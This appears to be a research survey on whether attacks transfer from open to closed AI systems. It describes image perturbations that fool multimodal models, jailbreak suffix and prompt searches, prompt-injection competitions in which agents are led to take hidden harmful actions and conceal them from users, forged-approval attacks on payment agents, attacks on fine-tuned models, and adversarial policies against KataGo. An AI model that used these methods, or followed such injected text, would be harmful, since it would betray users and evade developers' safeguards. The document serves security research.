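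The Google result shows that an attacker could fool a closed service in 2019 without using an open model. But SimBA relied on the probabilities, and thousands of nearly identical queries might attract attention. Removing the correct labels is also easier than making a model output a label the attacker has chosen.

### Making closed models describe a different picture

Commercial multimodal models usually answer questions about a picture in ordinary text, without giving a probability for every object. An attacker querying one therefore has less information to guide the search than Guo and colleagues had, so a good open surrogate should be more useful.

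Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used open models to alter pictures so that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would describe something else. In one example, all three described a picture of a panda as a dog. The attacker starts with the original picture and a target picture that shows what the model should report:

1. They cover part of the original with a grey square and ask Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to describe the result. They also ask whether it shows the target's subject, and then try to persuade the model that it does. They repeat this with the square in 40 places.
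2. They give each region a score, which is higher if covering it changes the description a lot or makes the model readier to report the target's subject. The attack concentrates its changes on high-scoring regions.
3. They use gradients from eight open vision networks to make the altered picture resemble the target.

In simplified form, the last step solves this problem:

minimise Σ wᵢ · [ 1 − cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(t) ) ], with no entry of δ larger than 16/255 in either direction

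Here x is the original picture, t is the target picture and δ is the change. Network i turns a picture into a list of numbers, fᵢ, and the attack gives that network weight wᵢ. The cosine is 1 when the lists for the altered picture and the target point in the same direction, so the sum falls as their directions get closer. The full method also matches the two pictures part by part. The bound lets each pixel value change by up to 16 brightness levels.

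The attackers never queried the three closed models while making the pictures. They used 100 pairs of pictures and reported success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini and 64% on Claude.

#### What counted as success

An attack counted as successful if the closed model's description of the altered picture was similar enough to its description of the target. An automated judge rated the similarity from 0 to 1, and the threshold was only 0.3. The researchers also chose three keywords for each target and checked how many the description of the altered picture mentioned or implied.

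| Measure of success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.3 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| Most human judges saw a match | 92% | 79% | 62% |
| At least one of three keywords | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| At least two keywords | 35% | 26% | 24% |
| All three keywords | 19% | 16% | 10% |

The human judges didn't know the automated scores, and their verdicts suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable threshold for a rough match. Unrelated descriptions don't often pass it by accident, since AttackVLM, an older attack, reached it no more than 4% of the time. The attack can usually introduce the target's general subject, but the keyword results show that it seldom reproduces the details.

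Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested stricter thresholds and smaller changes with a second version of the attack, which puts its questions about the grey squares to the closed model itself instead of Qwen3-VL:

| Required similarity | Largest change | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 levels | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 16 levels | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 16 levels | 45% | 40% | 11% |
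| 0.3 | 8 levels | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 4 levels | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The result for Claude depends heavily on the larger change. An attacker who kept changes within 8 brightness levels, a common limit in research on image classifiers, would almost always fail against Claude. GPT-5 was still easy to mislead at that limit.

Averaging neighbouring pixels also weakened the attack. In a separate test on 50 pictures, it reduced the success rate on GPT-5 from 94% to 56%, while JPEG compression made little difference. The attackers hadn't adapted the pictures to survive averaging, and doing so might recover some of the lost success rate.

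#### How much the open models contributed

Questioning the closed models directly took 121 queries per picture and cost 15 to 21 cents. It raised the success rates by only 4 to 6 percentage points over the version that used Qwen3-VL, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 pictures per model. Anyone with the open models could therefore do nearly as well without alerting the provider.

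Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also compared their method with a version of AttackVLM that improves its pictures by querying the closed model. With the same number of queries as their method, up to 241 per picture, AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time. This supports the argument that attackers need fewer queries to a closed model when they can use open ones. However, AttackVLM did poorly even with 800 queries, so a better query attack might narrow the gap.

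The success rates depend on the method as well as on access. Two earlier attacks that use only open surrogates, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, did about as well as the new one on GPT-5 and Gemini, but on Claude they succeeded only 9% and 20% of the time, respectively. When the researchers removed the questions about grey squares from the second version of their attack, its success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, while the rates for the other two models fell by only a few points. Claude therefore appeared resistant to the earlier attacks partly because of where the attackers had put their changes.

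A new open release may add little to this threat. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-VL with the older Qwen2.5-VL, the success rates fell by only one or two percentage points, to 92%, 80% and 62%. The marginal risk of releasing Qwen3-VL was therefore almost zero for this attack, because attackers already had Qwen2.5-VL and the eight vision networks.

The closed models were also no harder to fool than the open ones. The same attack had an average success rate of 69% on five open vision-language models, with a high of 81% on LLaVA. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than any of the five.

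### Why these pictures transfer when universal jailbreaks mostly didn't

Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer when they tried to make universal image jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's pictures only have to make a model describe one picture as another, which is easier. The attack changes what the picture appears to show, so the model can follow its training and answer honestly.

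The attacks also use their surrogates differently. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized each picture using whole vision-language models, including their connectors. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy altered a picture to make eight vision networks represent it like a real target picture, without using gradients from any language model. If a closed model's vision network has learned similar features, it will probably represent the altered picture like the target, and the model's connector will then process it much as it would an ordinary photograph of the target.

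Making a model misdescribe a picture is also an easier goal than jailbreaking it. A description that mentions a dog but gets the background wrong can pass the 0.3 threshold, while a jailbreak has to produce an answer that is both harmful and useful. Cui and colleagues later transferred universal jailbreaks between open models, so the harder goal is possible, but we can't use high success rates for misdescribed pictures to predict how often a jailbreak would work on the same closed models.

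## Do attacks found on open systems work on closed ones: language models and agents

For their 2023 test on commercial chatbots, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes with GCG, their gradient-guided search. Two came from separate runs against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third from a run that added two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. Each run optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests. The researchers then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 test requests:

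| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request with the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Up to four suffixes in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. In the last row, the attacker had four tries per request and needed only one success. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful, which makes PaLM-2 look weaker than it would under the rule they used for the other models.

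Transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the 500-step search and then declined, while the loss on the open models levelled off. One of the researchers also reworded each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work.

Claude 2 resisted almost every suffix, so even in 2023 an attacker's chances depended heavily on the target.

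### Attempts on newer closed models

Later tests of the same kind of suffix found much less transfer. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes worked 17.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5. TAP, which has a language model write and prune branching sets of prompts, worked 9.5% and 7.5% of the time, respectively. GCG's low rates may reflect weak suffixes rather than a fix by OpenAI, since GCG succeeded only 9% of the time when used directly on Llama 2 in the same study.

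A stronger gradient attack doesn't necessarily transfer better to newer models. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the search objective. The search first makes refusals less likely, then penalises answers that begin by agreeing but turn out to be harmless. The attack succeeded every time on three open models, where GCG succeeded between 54% and 98% of the time. Suffixes developed on Vicuna 7B worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models.

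Attacks in ordinary language have done better. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary search to write fake conversations that lead up to a harmful request. The attacker sends the whole conversation in one message, so the target model never takes part in the earlier turns. Another model scores each reply for harm from 0 to 5, and the search builds on the highest-scoring conversations.

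The search found successful attacks on OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b for 90% of 50 harmful requests. The researchers then sent the 40 most harmful attacks, unchanged, to five closed models. They counted an attack as successful if it scored 4 or more, meaning the model gave a nearly complete harmful answer.

| Closed model | Success rate of the 40 attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 70% |
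| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b have the same developer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash was just as vulnerable. The rates cover only the strongest attacks, since the researchers had already discarded any that didn't fully work on the open model.

The search used only the victim's replies, so an attacker could have run it directly on GPT-5. The researchers didn't run it on the closed models for comparison, so the transfer rates don't show how much effort searching on the open model saved.

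#### An open model that writes the attacks

An attacker can also use an open model to write attack prompts, without using it as a stand-in for the victim. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in gradually, in any order. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes how an attacker can fix the answer they want and have the diffusion model fill in a prompt likely to come before it.

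If each prompt has a probability α of working on the victim, the chance that at least one of N prompts works is:

1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

Even if α is only 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 prompts works is 63%. The researchers generated 100 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and sent them to GPT-5 with reasoning set to its minimum. At least one prompt worked for 53% of the requests. Random changes to the characters of the request worked for 13%. Suffixes made on a small Llama model with GCG, a method from 2023, worked for only 4%, even with 100 tries per request.

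The paper attributes the transfer to shared training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they tend to learn similar associations between prompts and answers. A prompt based on these associations doesn't depend on one model's weights. As evidence, the paper compares three diffusion models and finds that those trained on more text produced better attacks against the most resistant open targets. One of the three also began training as an ordinary left-to-right model, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

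An ordinary chat service wouldn't let a user hold the answer fixed while the model fills in the prompt. The attack therefore depends on an open release, even though it uses no gradients and the released model needn't resemble the victim. It also depends on the kind of model released, since diffusion models further trained to answer questions were poor at writing attacks.

### Rerunning agent attacks on every model

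The most detailed evidence on agents comes from a three-week public competition in prompt injection, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

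Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to plant text, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to carry out a particular harmful action and usually also had to give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent sorting email to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The participants could see the conversation up to the planted text and knew which action they had to cause, so they had more information than real attackers usually do.

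The website hid the models' names, so participants couldn't favour or avoid a particular developer. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To measure transfer, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 2,679 attacks, which they reran on all 13 models and two others. (Models that can't read images faced 2,449 of them.)

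| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (closed) | 1–5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks don't always work twice, even on the same model. When the researchers reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had originally succeeded, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks from Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have worked about as reliably on some other models as on Opus itself.

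#### Did practising on Qwen save any effort?

Participants who attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly succeeded in 1.0% of attempts, and attacks that had already worked on Qwen succeeded in 1%. On Claude Opus 4.5, direct attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time and attacks transferred from Qwen never succeeded. The transferred attacks therefore seem to have had no advantage over direct attempts on either Claude model. The comparison is rough, but if anything it should favour the transferred attacks, because the direct attempts include participants' early failures.

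Practising on Qwen would have helped an attacker a great deal against the more vulnerable models. Attacks that beat Qwen worked on those models at least 25% of the time, while direct attempts worked no more than 8.5% of the time on any model.

Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but did not work on any closed model. They selected these from a larger set, presumably because they are safer to publish, so we can't use the count to estimate how often attacks on Qwen fail on other models.

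Some attacks needed only small edits to work widely. The researchers searched the successful attacks for near-copies and found a group of 63, all written by one participant, that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a technique like this can reuse it on many products with little extra work.

### Why attacks from robust models transfer better

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work on vulnerable models, but better-trained models have learned to ignore them.

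Part of the asymmetry needs no theory about training. It appears whenever two models fall for different numbers of the same attacks, as the benchmark of Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, illustrates. They tested six models as web agents on copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. Each agent faced the same 630 combinations of a task and a planted message, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked a malicious button or link. The transfer rate from model A to model B is then:

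attacks that beat both A and B ÷ attacks that beat A

Of the attacks, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. The transfer rate is therefore 89% (71 of 80) from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and 26% (71 of 273) in the other direction.

The overlap is more informative than the asymmetry. If the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5 had been a random selection from the 630, about 35 of them would also have worked on DeepSeek-R1, but 71 did. So the two models share weaknesses, even though they come from different companies.

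The benchmark also gives an idea of how useful an open model is for choosing attacks. Suppose an attacker tries all 630 on an open model and keeps the ones that work:

| Attacks sent to the closed model | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 630 | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| Those that beat DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 39% | 54% |
| Those that beat gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 52% | 67% |
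| Those that beat Llama 4 Maverick | 57% | 78% | 72% |

This selection would raise the success rate on GPT-5 from 13% to between 26% and 57%, without sending GPT-5 a single test query.

Llama 4 Maverick is the best model in this table for choosing attacks, because the attacks that worked on it seem to work on almost any model. Other attacks probably failed because the agent often got stuck before clicking anything malicious, rather than because it is well defended. It completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks.

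Some of the overlap may come from the web pages rather than the attackers' text. Buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and for most failures of every other model. In a separate test that kept the task the same, attacks using buttons succeeded 46% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 6% for links. The same attack can therefore work on two models because both tend to click buttons, even if they respond differently to the persuasive wording.

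#### Weak models and open models

The attacks on Qwen failed on Claude because Qwen was easy to beat, so people could succeed with attacks that wouldn't work on a more resistant model. Qwen's public weights weren't the reason. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, which is closed, was about as vulnerable in the reruns, where 51% of the attacks worked on it and 53% worked on Qwen.

The open models in the competition were generally less robust than the closed ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of openness from that of weak defences. If the pattern holds, an open model as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 would be a much better place to develop attacks than the current open models. For now, someone who wants an attack that works everywhere would do better to develop it on a robust closed model, despite the cost and the risk of detection.

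The participants also attacked the open models through the same website as the closed ones, with only black-box access, so they could not use the weights. They had little reason to keep improving an attack once it had beaten Qwen. An attacker targeting Claude could continue until the attack worked on several open models in many different situations.

The 0% therefore measures how well people's first successes transferred, and doesn't limit what a determined attacker could develop with a downloaded copy. One reason for caution is that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran an automated search on one open model and found jailbreaks that worked at least 15% of the time on newer Claude models. Those jailbreaks were requests for harmful text, though, and a model may resist prompt injections better or worse than jailbreaks.

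A bias in the other direction may have inflated the transfer rates. Participants could take an attack that had worked on one model and try it on the next, which makes the attacks on different models more alike than if separate groups had written them.

### An earlier competition with the same pattern

Gray Swan AI had run a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Participants could message the agent directly or plant text in the material it read. Planted text had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct messages.

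The organisers chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. As in the later competition, attacks that had succeeded against robust models transferred best, and attacks from many sources worked on vulnerable models. The same attacks also tended to work on models from the same developer. The same company ran both competitions in a similar way, so their results aren't fully independent.

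The 2025 results cover 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, weren't in the competition. The attacks collected during the competition worked on them too. Across all the models, one attack per scenario caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. A new closed model can therefore be vulnerable when it is released to attacks developed on its predecessors and competitors.

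These figures are high partly because attackers got several tries. An agent that reads hundreds of emails a day also gives attackers many tries, but only if they can send that many emails without being blocked.

### Payment agents, where little transferred

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found much less transfer. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize fund, people tried to persuade a simulated bank's payment agent to break its rules. Uchibeke later replayed all 4,371 recorded attacks against 14 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

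The most useful results come from three set-ups in which the agent could pay only approved recipients. An attack succeeded if money went to anyone else, which the bank's own records show without a judge having to interpret the agent's words. Uchibeke replayed each attack twice, once with only the attacker's last message and once with all of their messages in order:

| Models beaten by the attack | Last message only | All messages |
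|---|---|---|
| None | 2,799 attacks | 2,736 attacks |
| One | 10 | 33 |
| Two | 0 | 28 |
| Three | 0 | 8 |
| Four | 0 | 3 |
| Five | 0 | 1 |

No attack worked on more than five of the 14 models. Uchibeke concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching models, but that switching would give it no general protection.

Transfer was rare mainly because few attacks succeeded at all. When Uchibeke sent all the messages, about 0.35% of the replays succeeded. But from the counts in the table, an attack that worked on one model had roughly a 10% chance of working on any other, so success on one model did help predict success on another.

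Most of this effect comes from one technique, a forged record showing that a security check had already approved the recipient. Eight sessions contained 103 attacks that used it, and these account for 111 of the 130 successes with all messages. They worked on seven models, including the open DeepSeek V4 models and the closed GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They never worked on the Claude or Gemini models or GPT-6 Astra, which include several of the strongest models.

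Several differences from the competitions could explain why Uchibeke found so little transfer. Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded, while Uchibeke also replayed failed ones. The payment agents had an explicit list of approved recipients, so an attack had to overcome a clear rule instead of exploiting a vague instruction. The original attacker also wrote each message in response to a particular agent, so when the conversation is replayed, a different model may give a reply that makes the next message pointless. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the victim would avoid this last problem by rehearsing the conversation with it.

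There were few independent discoveries. One session produced 67 of the 140 successes, so a single inventive participant could have changed the result. Uchibeke also founded the company that makes the payment check the study was designed to test. A vendor has a reason to emphasise how often models fail without its product but little reason to understate transfer, and the data are public.

In a fourth set-up, the agent had no permission to make payments, but the bank instructed it to try anyway and said that a guard would stop it. In this set-up, 13 attacks each beat 13 models. This mostly shows that the models followed the bank's instructions, so it shouldn't count as evidence that attacks transfer.

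### Weaknesses inherited through fine-tuning

Developers have fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 for customer service, document processing and writing code, and the private models they produce may inherit its weaknesses.

*One Leak Away* also describes an attack that uses its predictions of which jailbreaks will carry over. The attack, called Probe-Guided Projection, has four steps:

1. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the open model on different public datasets. These copies stand in for the private model.
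2. They collect jailbreaks that work on the original and test them on each copy.
3. For each copy, they train a simple classifier to separate the jailbreaks that carried over from those that didn't, using only the original model's activations. The classifier gives a direction in which activations tend to move when a jailbreak carries over.
4. They make random edits to a suffix and keep the versions that push the original model's activations furthest in the useful directions.

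In each layer of the network, the score for a suffix is:

score = Δ · u₀ + λ · average of (Δ · uₘ)

Here Δ is the change the suffix causes in the layer's activations, u₀ is the direction associated with a successful jailbreak of the original model, and uₘ is the direction from step 3 for copy m. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attacker gives to transfer. The attack averages the scores over the layers where the classifiers work well. The attacker never queries the private model.

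The researchers tested the attack on eight families of open models, with five fine-tuned versions of each. When they attacked one version, they used the other four as the attacker's copies. An attack counted as successful only if the same prompt worked on both the open original and the private version. The table gives four of the families:

| Open model | GCG developed on the open model | GCG run directly on the private version | Probe-Guided Projection |
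|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 34.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | 59.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |

Probe-Guided Projection was developed without access to the private versions, yet it did better against them than GCG did with full access. Access to the target can still help. AutoDAN beat Probe-Guided Projection in four of the eight families when it worked directly on the private versions.

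White-box access to the open original matters because every step of the search reads its activations. Gradients matter less. On the Llama 2 versions, the attack succeeded 52% to 65% of the time when it chose its edits by gradient and 66% to 78% of the time when it made random edits.

The Llama 2 versions kept some of their safety training after fine-tuning. A well-known handwritten jailbreak never worked on them, so they still refused at least some harmful requests. Further training on human preferences reduced the new attack's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, and compressing the models made little difference.

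Attacks usually transferred best when the attacker developed them on the target's base model, but this wasn't essential. Prompts developed on one model family often worked more than 60% of the time on private versions from another, although those developed on Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% on other families. A company that keeps the name of its base model secret would therefore make an attack harder, but wouldn't prevent it.

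#### Can a company break the link?

The same paper proposes a defence in which the company disguises a copy of the open model before fine-tuning it. The company secretly reorders some of the model's internal units and rescales parts of its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. A matching change elsewhere cancels each of these changes, so the model's answers stay the same.

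The defence cut the attack's success rate from 69.6% to 18.2% on the Llama 2 7B versions and from 75.8% to 28.0% on the Llama 3 versions. With the best existing defence, the rates were still 54.6% and 60.6%.

It isn't obvious why the defence works. Just after the disguise, the copy gives the same answer as the original to every prompt, including every jailbreak, so the protection must come from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change a model differently when its internal numbers are scaled differently. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might get around the defence by approximating the secret changes, and someone who can query the finished product could also attack it directly.

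The researchers made all the private models in these tests themselves, by fine-tuning on public datasets for following instructions, programming and mathematics. A commercial product would usually add hidden instructions, filters and perhaps its own safety training. The tests show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves many of the original model's weaknesses in place, but attacks would probably succeed less often against a product with these additions.

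## Who gains from a discovered exploit

When someone finds an exploit, the developer can train the system to resist it, and attackers can use or adapt it. KataGo is the best-documented example. Its developers repaired the program several times, and outside researchers kept attacking the repaired versions.

### KataGo's repairs

KataGo's weakness to early passing was easy to fix. After Wang and colleagues added their rule against early passes, the adversary that relied on them lost all 1,000 of its games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, and the program still won about 46% of its games against the version without it.

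The cyclic exploit, in which the adversary captures a ring of KataGo's stones, was harder to fix, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Starting in mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to train the weakness away by beginning 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. They wrote the first of these positions by hand and added more as online players found other kinds of ring, until the share of games reached a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary lost all 50 test games against the network released in May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

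Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired versions of the program. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

A 47% win rate isn't impressive in itself because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, anyone with a program's weights can win half their games against it by running a copy, with no training. These wins are still a sign of a serious weakness because an amateur can defeat a cyclic attack almost every time by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

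Tseng and colleagues continued the contest against later networks:

| KataGo network | Training on attack positions | Further training for the new attacker | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% |

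The last two attackers started from the May 2023 attacker, so someone starting from scratch would have needed over 3,000 more GPU-days. But a team that already had that attacker could beat the May 2024 network with the equivalent of ten days on 30 GPUs.

The drop in training compute doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to exploit. The researchers think the December attacker was slow to train because it worked through a long series of practice opponents and happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. The May 2024 attacker also did better than the December attacker against KataGo's December network when that network searched deeply.

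#### A second kind of attack

The researchers also trained an attacker from an early checkpoint that hadn't yet learned to make rings, hoping it would find a different exploit. It found the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

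The gift attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. When the researchers reported the attack, KataGo's developer checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the weakness had probably existed for some time before anyone looked for it.

In February 2024 the developer added positions from the gift attack and the December cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games, and the December cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. This repair took effect faster than the first one, but the network it produced lost 75% of its games to the next cyclic attacker.

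#### Who paid for the repairs

Blocking a known attack took little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo used about 18,000 GPU-days of training between the start of the repairs and May 2024. If games that began from attack positions made up a few tenths of a percent of that training, they used less than 100 GPU-days. The researchers used more than 4,000 GPU-days to train the four new attackers.

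Outsiders did the resource-intensive work of finding exploits for KataGo's developers, giving them game records and telling them about new weaknesses. If an attacker had kept an exploit secret, the developers would have had to find it with their own resources.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations before and after the first repair and found that training on the positions had changed the same few channels that respond when a group of stones closes into a ring. But the network seems to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. The later cyclic attacks differ mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, and a human player would defend against all of them in the same way.

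### Nine rounds of attack and repair

KataGo's developers had been reluctant to give up ordinary playing strength, so they trained on few attack positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough method, starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary:

1. They trained KataGo further, with 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that adversary.
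2. They trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, until it won most of its games at a chosen level of search or used up its compute budget.
3. They repeated both steps, for nine rounds in all.

Each repaired version soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it usually beat all the earlier ones too. But the ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

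The new adversaries in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did badly, so a developer who stopped after any of those rounds might have thought the method was working. The ninth adversary trained for longer and beat the repaired versions from all three rounds. The researchers therefore think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. An attack may fail because of a weak search rather than a strong defence.

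To test how the final version would do against someone who hadn't taken part in its training, the researchers trained a new attacker from the same early checkpoint that had led to the gift attack, without using any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended agent.

That percentage understates the compute the attack needed, because the defended agent's total includes all of KataGo's earlier training. The attacker used 1,401 GPU-days, nearly two-thirds of the original cyclic adversary's total. It was also much less successful against deeper search. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4% of its games and had stopped improving. Another attacker, which started from the fully trained original adversary, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when KataGo searched deeply.

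The new attacker again learned to capture rings, even though it hadn't started with that strategy. In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, a KataGo developer confirmed that this was still a cyclic attack and suggested that the exact variant an adversary finds matters little.

The nine rounds of training made KataGo noticeably worse at ordinary games. At 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version. The researchers used 18 times as much computation to train the adversaries as to train KataGo to resist them.

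### Changing the network's design

The third defence was the vision transformer described earlier, which lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary. Training the adversary took 2,632 GPU-days in total, more than four times the transformer's 563. Most of that was earlier training against KataGo, and the additional training took about 400 GPU-days, less than the transformer's own training.

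KataGo has since adopted transformers for a different reason. Version 1.17.0, announced on 29 July 2026, is the first official release to support them, and the developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of the cyclic attack on these networks.

The earlier experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also cite work on a network that combines the two designs, which handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional network but still misjudged some. KataGo's new networks might do better than either if, unlike the researchers' transformer, they have also trained on positions from the known attacks.

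### What the repairs achieved

Tseng and colleagues judge a Go program by whether it avoids blunders an ordinary player wouldn't make, how much computation an attacker needs to beat it, and how much it benefits from extra search. None of the three defences met the first standard.

The defences increased the computation needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues had already found that attacking the repaired KataGo took more computation per percentage point of win rate than attacking the original. They thought that much more of the training used to repair KataGo might eventually make exploiting it take too much computation to be feasible.

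Extra search also protects the repaired versions better than the original KataGo. The original lost 72% of its games at 10 million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536, and the new attacker from the nine-round experiment almost never won at 4,096. As a baseline, the researchers measured how quickly extra search helps a program beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. By this standard, extra search was fairly effective against the gift attacker and the new attacker, but it helped less against the strongest cyclic attackers than against the copy.

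A Go program might become fully secure if it trained on enough different attacks, since it can learn to resist each one easily, but producing the attacks is difficult. A faster way to find exploits would therefore help the defender, as Casper and colleagues argued when they proposed reading a victim's activations to find them. If the program is openly released, attackers could use the same method.

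### The same problem in other agents

Repairs fail in similar ways outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes victim agents that trained against three fixed adversaries in a multiplayer game but lost their resistance when they faced a different number of retrained adversaries.

The settings that make an attack strongest can depend on the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 combinations of settings for one attack against six defences. The strongest 5% against one defence were mostly different from the strongest 5% against another. A developer who tests a repair with the settings that worked before the repair will probably overestimate how well it works.

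AI agents can now write both attacks and repairs. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents attacked and defended the software of a simulated car and a simulated walking robot for eight rounds. Each agent had 40 minutes per session for the car and 60 for the robot. Some repairs held, but other attacks kept working, and in the fifth and sixth rounds the attackers began to target the new defence itself. The experiment was run only once for each machine, so it isn't clear how often either side would win. But if both sides can respond within an hour, the time a repair takes to reach users matters more.

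### Getting a repair to users

The owner of a closed service can repair it for everyone at once. When OpenAI changed how its API handled token biases, none of its customers had to install anything. The owner can also keep changing the service. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while attackers are still trying to learn an exploit, which isn't possible for a file on someone else's computer.

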